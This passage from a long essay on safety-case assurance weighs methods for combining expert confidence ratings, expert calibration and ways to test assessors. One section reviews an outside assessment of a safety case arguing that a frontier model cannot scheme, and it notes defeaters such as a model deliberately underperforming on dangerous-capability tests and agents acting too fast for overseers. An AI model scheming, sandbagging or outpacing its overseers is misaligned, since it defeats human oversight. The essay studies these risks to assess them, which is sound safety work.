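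In the example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle has a 95% chance. If it isn't, those chances fall to 50% and 2%. A faulty program passes the tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with an incorrect one. A correct program always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with an incorrect one.

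With these inputs, a faulty program passes 14% of the time. (The report gives 33%, but its printed table does not produce that figure.) If the oracle were just as reliable overall but its errors were independent of the program's, a faulty program would pass 6.5% of the time. The shared specification more than doubles the chance of missing a fault, and none of the simple formulas would show this increase.

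Passing the test raises confidence in the program from 98.5% to 99.8%. A failed test still leaves a 68% chance that the program is correct, because the oracle often causes the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the inputs "from the air", and they value the network mainly for "what if" questions. The network can't be generated automatically from a safety case, because the argument doesn't show which subclaims share a cause, so a person has to identify shared causes such as the specification.

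### Four types of argument

Cyra and Górski had already matched the calculation to the type of argument in 2011. They call the reason for thinking that the premises support a conclusion a "warrant", and they distinguish four types:

| Type | Relation between premises and conclusion | How belief combines | If one premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Separate arguments each support the whole conclusion | Yager's rule | The other arguments still count |
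| Complementary | Each premise covers part of the conclusion | Weighted average | The conclusion loses some support |
| Necessary and sufficient list | The conclusion is true exactly when all the premises are | Product | The conclusion is false |
| Sufficient list | The conclusion is true if all the premises are | Product | Nothing follows |

In every type except the alternative one, they also multiply by belief in the warrant.

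The two kinds of list come from their health-advice system. Data from a patient's device is reliable if and only if both the device and the transmission channel are reliable, so a faulty channel means unreliable data. Conformity with the European directive on medical devices is also a reason to trust the data, but a device without it may still work perfectly. Suppose one premise has a belief of 0.8 and no disbelief, the other has a disbelief of 0.6 and no belief, and the warrant is certain. The necessary and sufficient list gives the conclusion a disbelief of 0.6, while the sufficient list gives it neither belief nor disbelief. Bloomfield and Rushby's single number cannot show this difference, and they would expect the team to deal with the adverse evidence before calculating anything.

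Complementary arguments closely resemble partitioned steps, and alternative arguments resemble diverse ones. When neither source assigns any disbelief, Yager's rule gives the same result as multiplying doubts, so two beliefs of 0.6 again combine to 0.84. This also explains the increase from 49% to 74%. In belief functions, the other 51% would be uncommitted, so two sources that each partly support the claim should support it more strongly together.

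Real arguments often fall between the alternative and complementary types. For example, a general medical examination and a set of laboratory tests cover some of the same aspects of a patient's health. Cyra and Górski advise treating the argument as alternative if the overlap is significant and complementary if it isn't. With two equally weighted beliefs of 0.6 and a certain warrant, a slight change in the overlap can therefore move the conclusion from 0.84 (alternative) to 0.60 (complementary).

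### How strong subclaims hide a weak one

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one is Yamamoto's weighted average. They looked for counterexamples by altering each method's own published example, so that nobody could attribute a counterexample to an odd choice of weights. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

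In six methods, good evidence for most of the argument could hide missing or adverse evidence elsewhere. The arithmetic is easy to see with an equally weighted average. Suppose a safety argument has 20 subclaims, one for each hazard, with confidence of 0.99 in 19 of them and 0.05 in the last:

(19 × 0.99 + 0.05)/20 = 0.943.

If every hazard must be under control for the claim to be true, the chance that it is true is at most 5%, and about 4% if the subclaims are independent. A board might well accept the claim if it were given a figure of 94% instead.

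Graydon and Holloway's version uses Ayoub and colleagues' method, which is based on belief functions. In their example, a system has 21 hazards, and engineers have a formal proof that they eliminated one of them. Someone then discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the proof software, so the proof does not show that the hazard was eliminated. Support for the claim about that hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.05, but support for the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765.

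In three methods, the result depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. If the analyst combines 19 of the 21 hazards into one broad hazard, the result of Ayoub's formula with equal weights falls from 0.765 to 0.555, even though the system and the evidence are unchanged.

Other faults were each specific to one method. In a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. Another method summarised separately how often failures occur and how severe they are before combining the summaries. This discarded the information about which failures were severe, so the method gave identical results for two systems even though one carried about a million times the risk of the other.

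### Returning to the product

One response is to go back to multiplication. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, calculate a lower limit on belief in a conclusion:

belief ≥ m × r × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Here p₁ to pₙ are the beliefs in the premises, r is the belief that the general rule of inference is sound, and m is the probability that the rule and premises yield this particular conclusion. The formula leaves out every case in which a premise is false, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the conclusion would be then. It also assumes the premises are independent once the evidence is known. If the premises tend to fail in different cases rather than together, the true figure could be below this "limit", and only a limit based on the sum of doubts would be safe.

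One test of the model used a safety argument from Graydon and Holloway's review. Belief in the top claim was 0.81 with two hazards and 0.56 with twenty. When evidence about one of the twenty was missing or adverse, belief fell to 0.057, so the weak subclaim was no longer hidden. Low confidence that the hazard list was complete lowered belief almost as much, to 0.063.

Graydon and Holloway had criticised Cyra and Górski's product for the opposite fault. In one of their examples, an analyst has "high" confidence or better that each of twenty hazards is under control, but the method gives "very low" confidence in the system. Whether that is a fault depends on what probabilities the words stand for. If "high" means 90%, thirteen independent hazards at that level have only a 25% chance of all being under control. Nešić and colleagues took "very high" as 0.99 and "high" as 0.9. Their model gave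 0.6 when thirteen of the hazards were "very high" and one was "high", and 0.19 when thirteen were "high" and one was "very high". A method that gives the same result for both cases is defective, but a low result may be correct when there is moderate doubt about each of twenty hazards.

Since belief falls as arguments grow, Nešić and colleagues suggest that the threshold for accepting the top claim should depend on the system's complexity, perhaps starting from the score of a system already known to be safe. This is hard to justify if the number is a probability. The acceptance threshold depends on the losses from a wrong decision, and a collision is just as serious when the car has more hazards. A lower threshold for complex systems would permit more risk where more can go wrong. Keeping the threshold and requiring more confidence in each subclaim would be more consistent, but would again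 require figures like Barrett and colleagues' 99.3%.

### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the counterexamples by requiring the argument to pass two other checks before anyone calculates anything. The team must first resolve every defeater or show that the remaining doubts pose a negligible risk. The assessors must then judge the argument logically sound, with each parent claim following from subclaims that they accept as true. A subclaim at 0.05 would fail, so the assessment would stop until the team had repaired the case, and the board would never see the average of 0.943.

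Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the objection that the average depends on how hazards are divided. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first into ten subclaims at 95% each and weights all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, since a sensible partition is rarely arbitrary. A better answer follows from their own formula. Its weights are shares of the risk, so the ten smaller subclaims should share the original weight of one half, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

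The reply works well against a subclaim that is almost certainly false. It works less well against one that experts rate only "tolerable". Suppose the twentieth subclaim has that rating instead of a confidence of 0.05. The logical check has only two outcomes. If the assessors don't accept the subclaim as true, the assessment stops, even though they may think it is probably true. If they do accept it, an analyst has to give "tolerable" a number. With the evenly spaced score of 0.667, the results are:

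| Twentieth subclaim | Average of the twenty | Product of the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| "Tolerable", scored 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.55 |

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the logical check can't mark a subclaim as true but less certain than the others. They expect the probabilities to expose such weak points, but here the average falls by only 1.6 percentage points, which is barely noticeable. They also suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, and the product would give a clear warning in this case.

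Looking for defeaters helps if the experts can say why they chose "tolerable". If they chose it because nobody has tested the detector on wet roads, the team can run those tests. The team could instead record the gap as a residual doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk, which combines the likelihood of a mistake with its worst consequence, is below a set limit. A gap that could lead to a pedestrian's death would rarely qualify. They also require someone to count the residual doubts, since ten minor ones may be acceptable when a hundred are not.

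An expert may also find the evidence only moderately convincing without having a specific objection. The team then has no defeater to resolve, and the rating enters the calculation. The board could address this by setting a minimum confidence for every subclaim in advance and reporting the lowest figure beside the total. But that minimum is another acceptance threshold, and someone has to decide whether a rating of "tolerable" meets it before the logical check can begin.

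### Experts first or argument first

So far, each subclaim has had a single figure or rating. When several experts judge each subclaim, the company can combine their judgements in two ways, which can give opposite answers. It can combine the judgements of each subclaim and then propagate the results up to the top claim, or it can let each expert reach a conclusion about the top claim and then combine those conclusions.

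Suppose three experts vote on claims A and B, and the top claim is true only if both are:

| | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of experts can accept each of two subclaims but reject their conjunction, even when every expert is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars know a version of it from courts where several judges have to agree on a verdict and the findings behind it.

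The order in which judgements are combined can matter even more when experts rate claims on a scale. In the same example, the experts might answer "acceptable" instead of "yes" and "rejectable" instead of "no", and the company might reasonably combine experts with the median and subclaims with the minimum. If it takes the medians first, both subclaims are "acceptable", and so is the top claim. If it takes each expert's minimum first, the results are "acceptable", "rejectable" and "rejectable", so the top claim's rating is the median, "rejectable", at the opposite end of the scale.

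Probabilities don't remove the problem. Let "yes" be 0.9 and "no" be 0.2, and suppose each expert considers A and B independent:

| Rule for experts | Rule for subclaims | Experts combined first | Subclaims combined first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Product | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Average | Product | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Average | Sum of doubts | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, both orders give the same result because both rules only add and average, although the results can differ if an expert's doubts total more than one. The order also makes no difference under a veto, where one expert's objection to any subclaim is enough to reject the top claim.

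A panel can vote on each subclaim or directly on the top claim, and neither method is always better. Suppose the top claim is true only if both of its subclaims are true, and each of three experts independently judges each subclaim correctly 80% of the time. If both subclaims are true, the panel accepts the top claim 80% of the time when it votes on the subclaims and 70% when it votes directly. If one subclaim is false, the panel wrongly accepts the top claim 9% of the time when it votes on the subclaims and 7% when it votes directly. Voting on the subclaims therefore makes the panel more likely to approve both safe and unsafe systems.

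Combining the experts' judgements first makes sense when they have different specialities, because a camera engineer's view can then be given more weight on claim A and a colleague's more weight on claim B. Combining the subclaims first makes sense when each expert understands the whole system, because it preserves each expert's beliefs about how the parts depend on each other. An expert who thinks that one flaw in the training data would make A and B fail together can account for this when judging the top claim, but not when rating A and B separately.

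When the two orders give different results, the company should find out why before choosing between them. Expert 2 may have seen the detector brake for a poster, and expert 3 may have seen it miss a child. If both reports are correct, A and B are both false, even though a majority accepted each. If the experts still disagree after reading each other's evidence, the company has to choose the order by a rule that the board set before seeing the ratings, so that nobody can choose the order to get the result they want.

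## Evidence on whether the numbers deserve trust

Suppose the five assessors agree on a 95% probability for claim A, that the pedestrian detector finds people early enough for the car to brake. To check whether their figures are calibrated, someone would have to collect many claims they rated at 95% and count how many turned out to be true. Weather forecasters can do this because they can see whether it rained, but there may never be a clear way to tell whether a claim that a system is acceptably safe was true.

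If a fleet drives 10 million miles without a death, that is little evidence that its cars cause at most one death per 100 million miles. The chance of such a record is 90% for cars exactly at that limit and 82% for cars twice as dangerous, so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the safer cars by only 1.1. A single death over the same distance would shift the odds the other way by a factor of 1.8, which isn't decisive either. People who agree on the death rate can still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

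### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

Because outcomes are scarce, people who test rating methods often measure repeatability or agreement instead of accuracy. Ratings are repeatable if an assessor gives the same claim the same rating twice. They agree if different assessors give the same rating, and they are accurate if they match the facts. Ratings that are repeatable and agree can still be inaccurate, just as two broken thermometers that always read 20 degrees give repeatable, matching readings whatever the temperature.

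Agreement does put a limit on accuracy. Suppose two assessors judge a long list of claims as true or false and give the same answer on a share m of them. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both are right in a share g of their agreements, their average accuracy is

gm + (1 − m)/2.

Since g can be anything from 0 to 1, the average accuracy lies between (1 − m)/2 and (1 + m)/2. Two assessors who agree 80% of the time (m = 0.8) could be right, on average, anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. High agreement is therefore necessary for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

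Tests of the calculation methods have similar limits. Diemert evaluated Certus, the language for combining verbal ratings, for its stability, sensitivity, expressiveness, workload and suitability for safety cases that change during operation. A method could do well on all five and still give wrong answers. Counterexamples like Graydon and Holloway's can show that a formula is flawed without any data on outcomes, but a formula that passes such tests may still give wrong answers if the expert judgements entered into it are bad.

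### When experts can judge risk

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) review evidence from several fields on whether experts are good at estimating the risk of major accidents. They point out that "expert" can mean someone whose opinion carries weight because of qualifications and experience, or someone who makes accurate forecasts. An organisation that treats expert estimates as measurements of risk assumes that people who fit the first description also fit the second.

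Experts might forecast better than other people because they have information that others lack, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting in general. The evidence that their information gives them an advantage is weak. In one study, insurance underwriters judged mortality risks only slightly better than members of the public, although they saw mortality data at work. Experts lose even this advantage when nobody knows the answer yet, and they may give narrower ranges than other people without being more accurate.

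The research has serious gaps. An influential early study that compared experts with the public on hazards included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist among its experts. Rowe and Wright reviewed eight other such comparisons, and none measured whose estimates were closer to the truth. The experts in these studies also disagreed with each other, which suggests that they were not accurate.

Experience builds skill only if people find out how their estimates turned out. Rae and Alexander cite an argument that the failure rates in safety standards are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least demanding level of the standard IEC 61508. An expert who gives a probability for such a rate is really endorsing the design and the development process. The argument overstates the difficulty for products with large fleets. The least demanding level allows a continuously running system up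 to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and a hundred machines could complete the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to demonstrate that rate in about four months. But that feedback comes after release and applies only to the version in use.

Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts deserve special weight on "well understood local causal mechanisms". Engineers can predict how a beam will bend or how a fire will spread because a few physical laws from one field determine the result. Predicting how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect global temperature is a different task from predicting how governments will respond. Even this advantage is disputed. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that a little knowledge of a field helps but further expertise adds nothing.

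Rae and Alexander support averaging several experts' estimates. If the true miss rate is 6% and two experts say 4% and 10%, their errors are 2 and 4 points, but their average, 7%, is off by only 1 point. If they say 8% and 10%, the average is off by 3 points, which is no better than picking one at random would do on average. Averaging beats a random pick when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth and otherwise does no worse on average.

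They found no evidence that more complicated methods do better. A review of maritime safety alone had identified more than thirty papers that estimate risk by putting expert opinions into Bayesian networks, and none of them showed an improvement in accuracy. This is a good reason to distrust elaborate ways of combining several opinions about the same quantity, but a weaker reason to distrust formulas that combine subclaims, because some of those follow from logic. If a car is safe only when two independent claims are both true, multiplying their probabilities is correct even if nobody has tested it on accident data.

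### Which claims about learned systems qualify

Claim A combines a question about physics with one about a neural network. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car with a half-second delay travels 9.7 metres before it brakes. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes 19.4²/(2 × 7), or 27 metres, so the detector has to find the pedestrian at least 37 metres away. An engineer can justify very high confidence in that figure for a dry road. Whether the network will recognise the pedestrian at that distance is much harder to predict:

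| Claim | What determines the answer | Well-understood local mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within 37 metres on a dry road | Speed, tyre grip and delay | Yes |
| The network finishes each calculation in time | A known amount of computing on known hardware | Yes |
| A computer with no network connection can't send files over the internet | The physical connections | Yes |
| The miss rate on the road will match the test result | Sampling theory, if the test images represent the road | Partly |
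| The detector recognises people in unfamiliar clothing | Learned responses that nobody can fully trace | No |
| A retrained detector keeps its earlier strengths | The same learned responses | No |
| An AI model can't deceive the people overseeing it | Its abilities, its goals and how people react | No |

Most of the claims that make learned systems hard to assess are in the lower half of the table. An expert may have useful opinions about them, but being right about braking distances is no evidence of being right about clothing. It makes sense for assessors to rate the two kinds of claim separately and, wherever possible, to rely on tests rather than opinion for those in the lower half.

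### Why practitioners seldom use numbers

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance. Nine had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for cars, six for defence and three for the nuclear industry. All 19 had used review to gain confidence in an argument, 12 had looked for defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, and one had a positive one.

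Their most basic objection was that nobody knows whether the methods work. Some said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Others doubted that people can reliably turn what they know about a piece of evidence into a number, or expected trouble defending "86% confidence" to a regulator. Thirteen mentioned the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by any method, and ten said quantitative results are hard to interpret.

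At least twelve of the thirteen critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system, so most of their opinions aren't based on experience. But developers of these methods can't expect practitioners to gain that experience on a nuclear plant before someone has shown that the methods work.

The interviews don't show that the popular methods are accurate either. One participant's team had produced safety cases for several releases of a product before it began looking for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that the earlier work had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. That is good evidence for looking for defeaters, but nobody knows how many problems remained, and participants complained that the search has no clear stopping point.

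### An outside review of a frontier safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. Its tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case with the Assurance 2.0 method.

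DeepMind provided no confidence figure, and the reviewers did not calculate one because they saw little point while the logic had gaps and defeaters remained unresolved. DeepMind had listed many of the defeaters itself. For example, AI agents may act too fast for human overseers, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. But the company did not estimate the risk from these residual doubts or explain why it was acceptable, so the reviewers concluded that nobody could accept that risk on that basis.

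The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses. The Knight Capital loss falls below it, but CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Because both cases were accidents, they show that ordinary oversight can fail badly, but not that a scheming model could exploit the failure.

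The reviewers then weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. One common confirmation measure is the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

It is positive if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, zero if the evidence makes no difference, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

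The same test result can give different support to a narrow claim and a broad one. In an invented example, a model fails a stealth test, which is 90% likely if it lacks the skills tested and 30% likely if it has them. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise even odds that the model lacks those skills to a probability of 75%. A broader claim is that the model lacks the stealth to cause harm in real use. A model with that much stealth might still fail this test 60% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.5 and even odds rise to a probability of 60%.

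The reviewers did not publish numbers like these. They considered the probabilities too subjective, and the tests overlapped. Instead they used five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

| Ability | The model does badly on DeepMind's tests | The model lacks the ability in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

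Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each failed test, eleven independent failures would raise a probability of 50% to 99%, but three would raise it only to 77%.

The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but they wrote that the outputs "were not directly useful". The five categories are also an ordinal scale, so another team might draw the line between "weak" and "moderate" elsewhere. Bloomfield co-developed the method, and the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had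 published it as research. Even so, the gaps they found are specific enough for DeepMind to answer.

### How far agreement can serve as a standard

AI companies hope to automate some safety research, which would require models that can judge research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals an experienced AI safety researcher prefers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would match those labels 77% of the time.

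Fable 5's score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If the 92 pairs were independent, 95% of guessers would score between about 40% and 60%, but the pairs are not fully independent because they reuse the same 50 proposals. The team tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been about a 38% chance that at least one would score above that range. The other 18 models all scored within it. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of skill.

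The human figure needs as much care. Ten researchers scored proposals individually, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the resulting preferences with those of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
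| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgements made with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. To build the benchmark, the team kept only these judgements and required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The 77% therefore describes cases where one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Safety assessors can't choose their cases this way, because they also have to rate claims they are unsure about.

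People can agree much more easily after talking to each other. When Diemert and colleagues analysed their interviews, two analysts separately labelled each passage and agreed on 57% of the detailed labels. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 97%. The discussion was a reasonable way to correct slips and clarify definitions, but two other analysts might have settled on different labels. A company could check whether its assessors' ratings depend on who was in the room by comparing the ratings they give after a meeting with ratings from a panel that didn't attend.

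Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements between researchers to one of them misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% to different views of what makes research valuable. Rereading can fix the first kind and experiments may settle the second, but the third can arise even when both researchers have understood everything correctly.

Agreement with experts is also an unreliable way to score a judge who may know better than they do. A perfect judge would match the labels only as often as the labels are right, so the 60% score alone is not enough to rule out that Fable 5 is right and the researchers share the same mistakes. This is unlikely for the models in general, because some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, which a good judge would not do. A commenter on LessWrong,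 where the team also announced *TASTE*, objected that the test was unfair to both sides because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

Experts' ratings can also depend on the question. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had more than 736 clinicians make 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored the answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. Models that clinicians often preferred could still give unsafe answers at a substantial rate. Asking clinicians which answer they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for asking them directly about safety. The safety scores are opinions too, so the study doesn't show which answers would have harmed patients.

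### Tests that a company could run

A company doesn't have to wait for accidents to learn something about its assessors. It could use four kinds of test:

| Test | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about measurable subclaims | Accuracy and calibration | Skill may not carry over to the top claim |
| Safety cases with planted flaws | Accuracy in finding faults | Real flaws may be harder to find |
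| Repeated blind ratings | Repeatability and agreement | Assessors may share the same mistakes |
| Operating data compared with earlier ratings | Accuracy after release | Rejected systems supply no data |

**Measurable subclaims**, like Cooke's test questions, can be checked soon after they are rated. One example is the subclaim that the next version of the detector will miss fewer than 7% of pedestrians on the track. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to each of 40 such subclaims. If the assessor is calibrated, about 36 should turn out true. If subclaims the assessor rates at 90% are true only 75% of the time, about 30 should, which is more than three standard deviations lower. A few dozen independent subclaims are therefore enough to expose serious overconfidence.

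To test the ratings, someone outside the panel plants a flaw in a sound part of a safety case, for instance by removing the wet-road tests or replacing a test report with one for an older version of the detector. The assessors then rate the flawed and original versions without knowing which is which. If their ratings barely differ, the ratings contain little information about the quality of the argument.

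The results can also suggest how many real flaws remain undetected. If the assessors find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the case probably had about 12/0.8 = 15 real flaws, so about 3 remain. If real flaws are harder to find, as they may well be, more than 3 remain. The company must remove every planted flaw before anyone uses the case.

In a repeated blind rating, assessors rate the same claims again some weeks later, in a different order and without seeing their earlier answers or anyone else's. This takes little effort, and if an assessor's ratings change much between rounds, that is enough reason not to rely on small differences between ratings.

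**Operating data.** The company records each rating before release and later compares it with what happened on the road. This comparison is useless if assessors can revise the rating after an incident. Herd and Heinemann describe related work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who pair each challenge to a safety case with counter-evidence that engineers can look for while the system operates. For example, if an assessor doubts that the detector can cope with wet roads, the car could count late detections in rain.

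These comparisons are biased because the company sees operating data only for the claims it accepted. If 98% of its "acceptable" claims prove true, it still doesn't know how many of its "rejectable" ones would have. It can get some of the missing data by continuing to test rejected versions on the track.

Planting flaws is probably the best first test, because the company knows the right answers and gets results within days. It can also measure repeatability with little extra work by repeating some claims in the same session. Any of the four tests could show that the assessors are not good enough for anyone to take a 99.9% probability of safety seriously, but none can show that such a figure is correct.

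### The value of the exercise without the number

People who use these methods can reply that the main benefit comes from working out the figure, not from the figure itself. Someone who has to put a probability on a claim must decide what the claim means, which evidence bears on it and what could make it false. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects, although few had used numbers to do it.

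In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which their team played the staff of an invented robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team tried to build on DeepMind's safety case and found the original proposal indefensible. It limited the agent to product development, added safeguards and replaced the decision to deploy it with a decision to pay for more controls and evidence. It made these changes without a formal confidence analysis, so the trial supports examining the argument carefully but provides no evidence that putting a number on confidence helps. The team also included people who had developed the method, and the exercise involved no real company or deadline.

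Turning ratings into numbers can also do harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Rae and Alexander argue that elaborate methods can make experts' estimates look more valid without making them more accurate. A precise figure makes both problems worse if managers read it and skip the list of doubts behind it.

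Rae and Alexander suggest describing risks in more detail and quantifying them less. A company could follow this advice and still use numbers privately to help its assessors find the weakest subclaims, while giving its board the doubts, the evidence and the tests that would settle those doubts. It could also test whether the numbers help by giving several teams the same safety case with planted flaws, then asking half of them to calculate a final probability and the rest only to list their doubts. If the teams that calculate a probability find no more flaws than the others in the same time, the company can stop asking for one.
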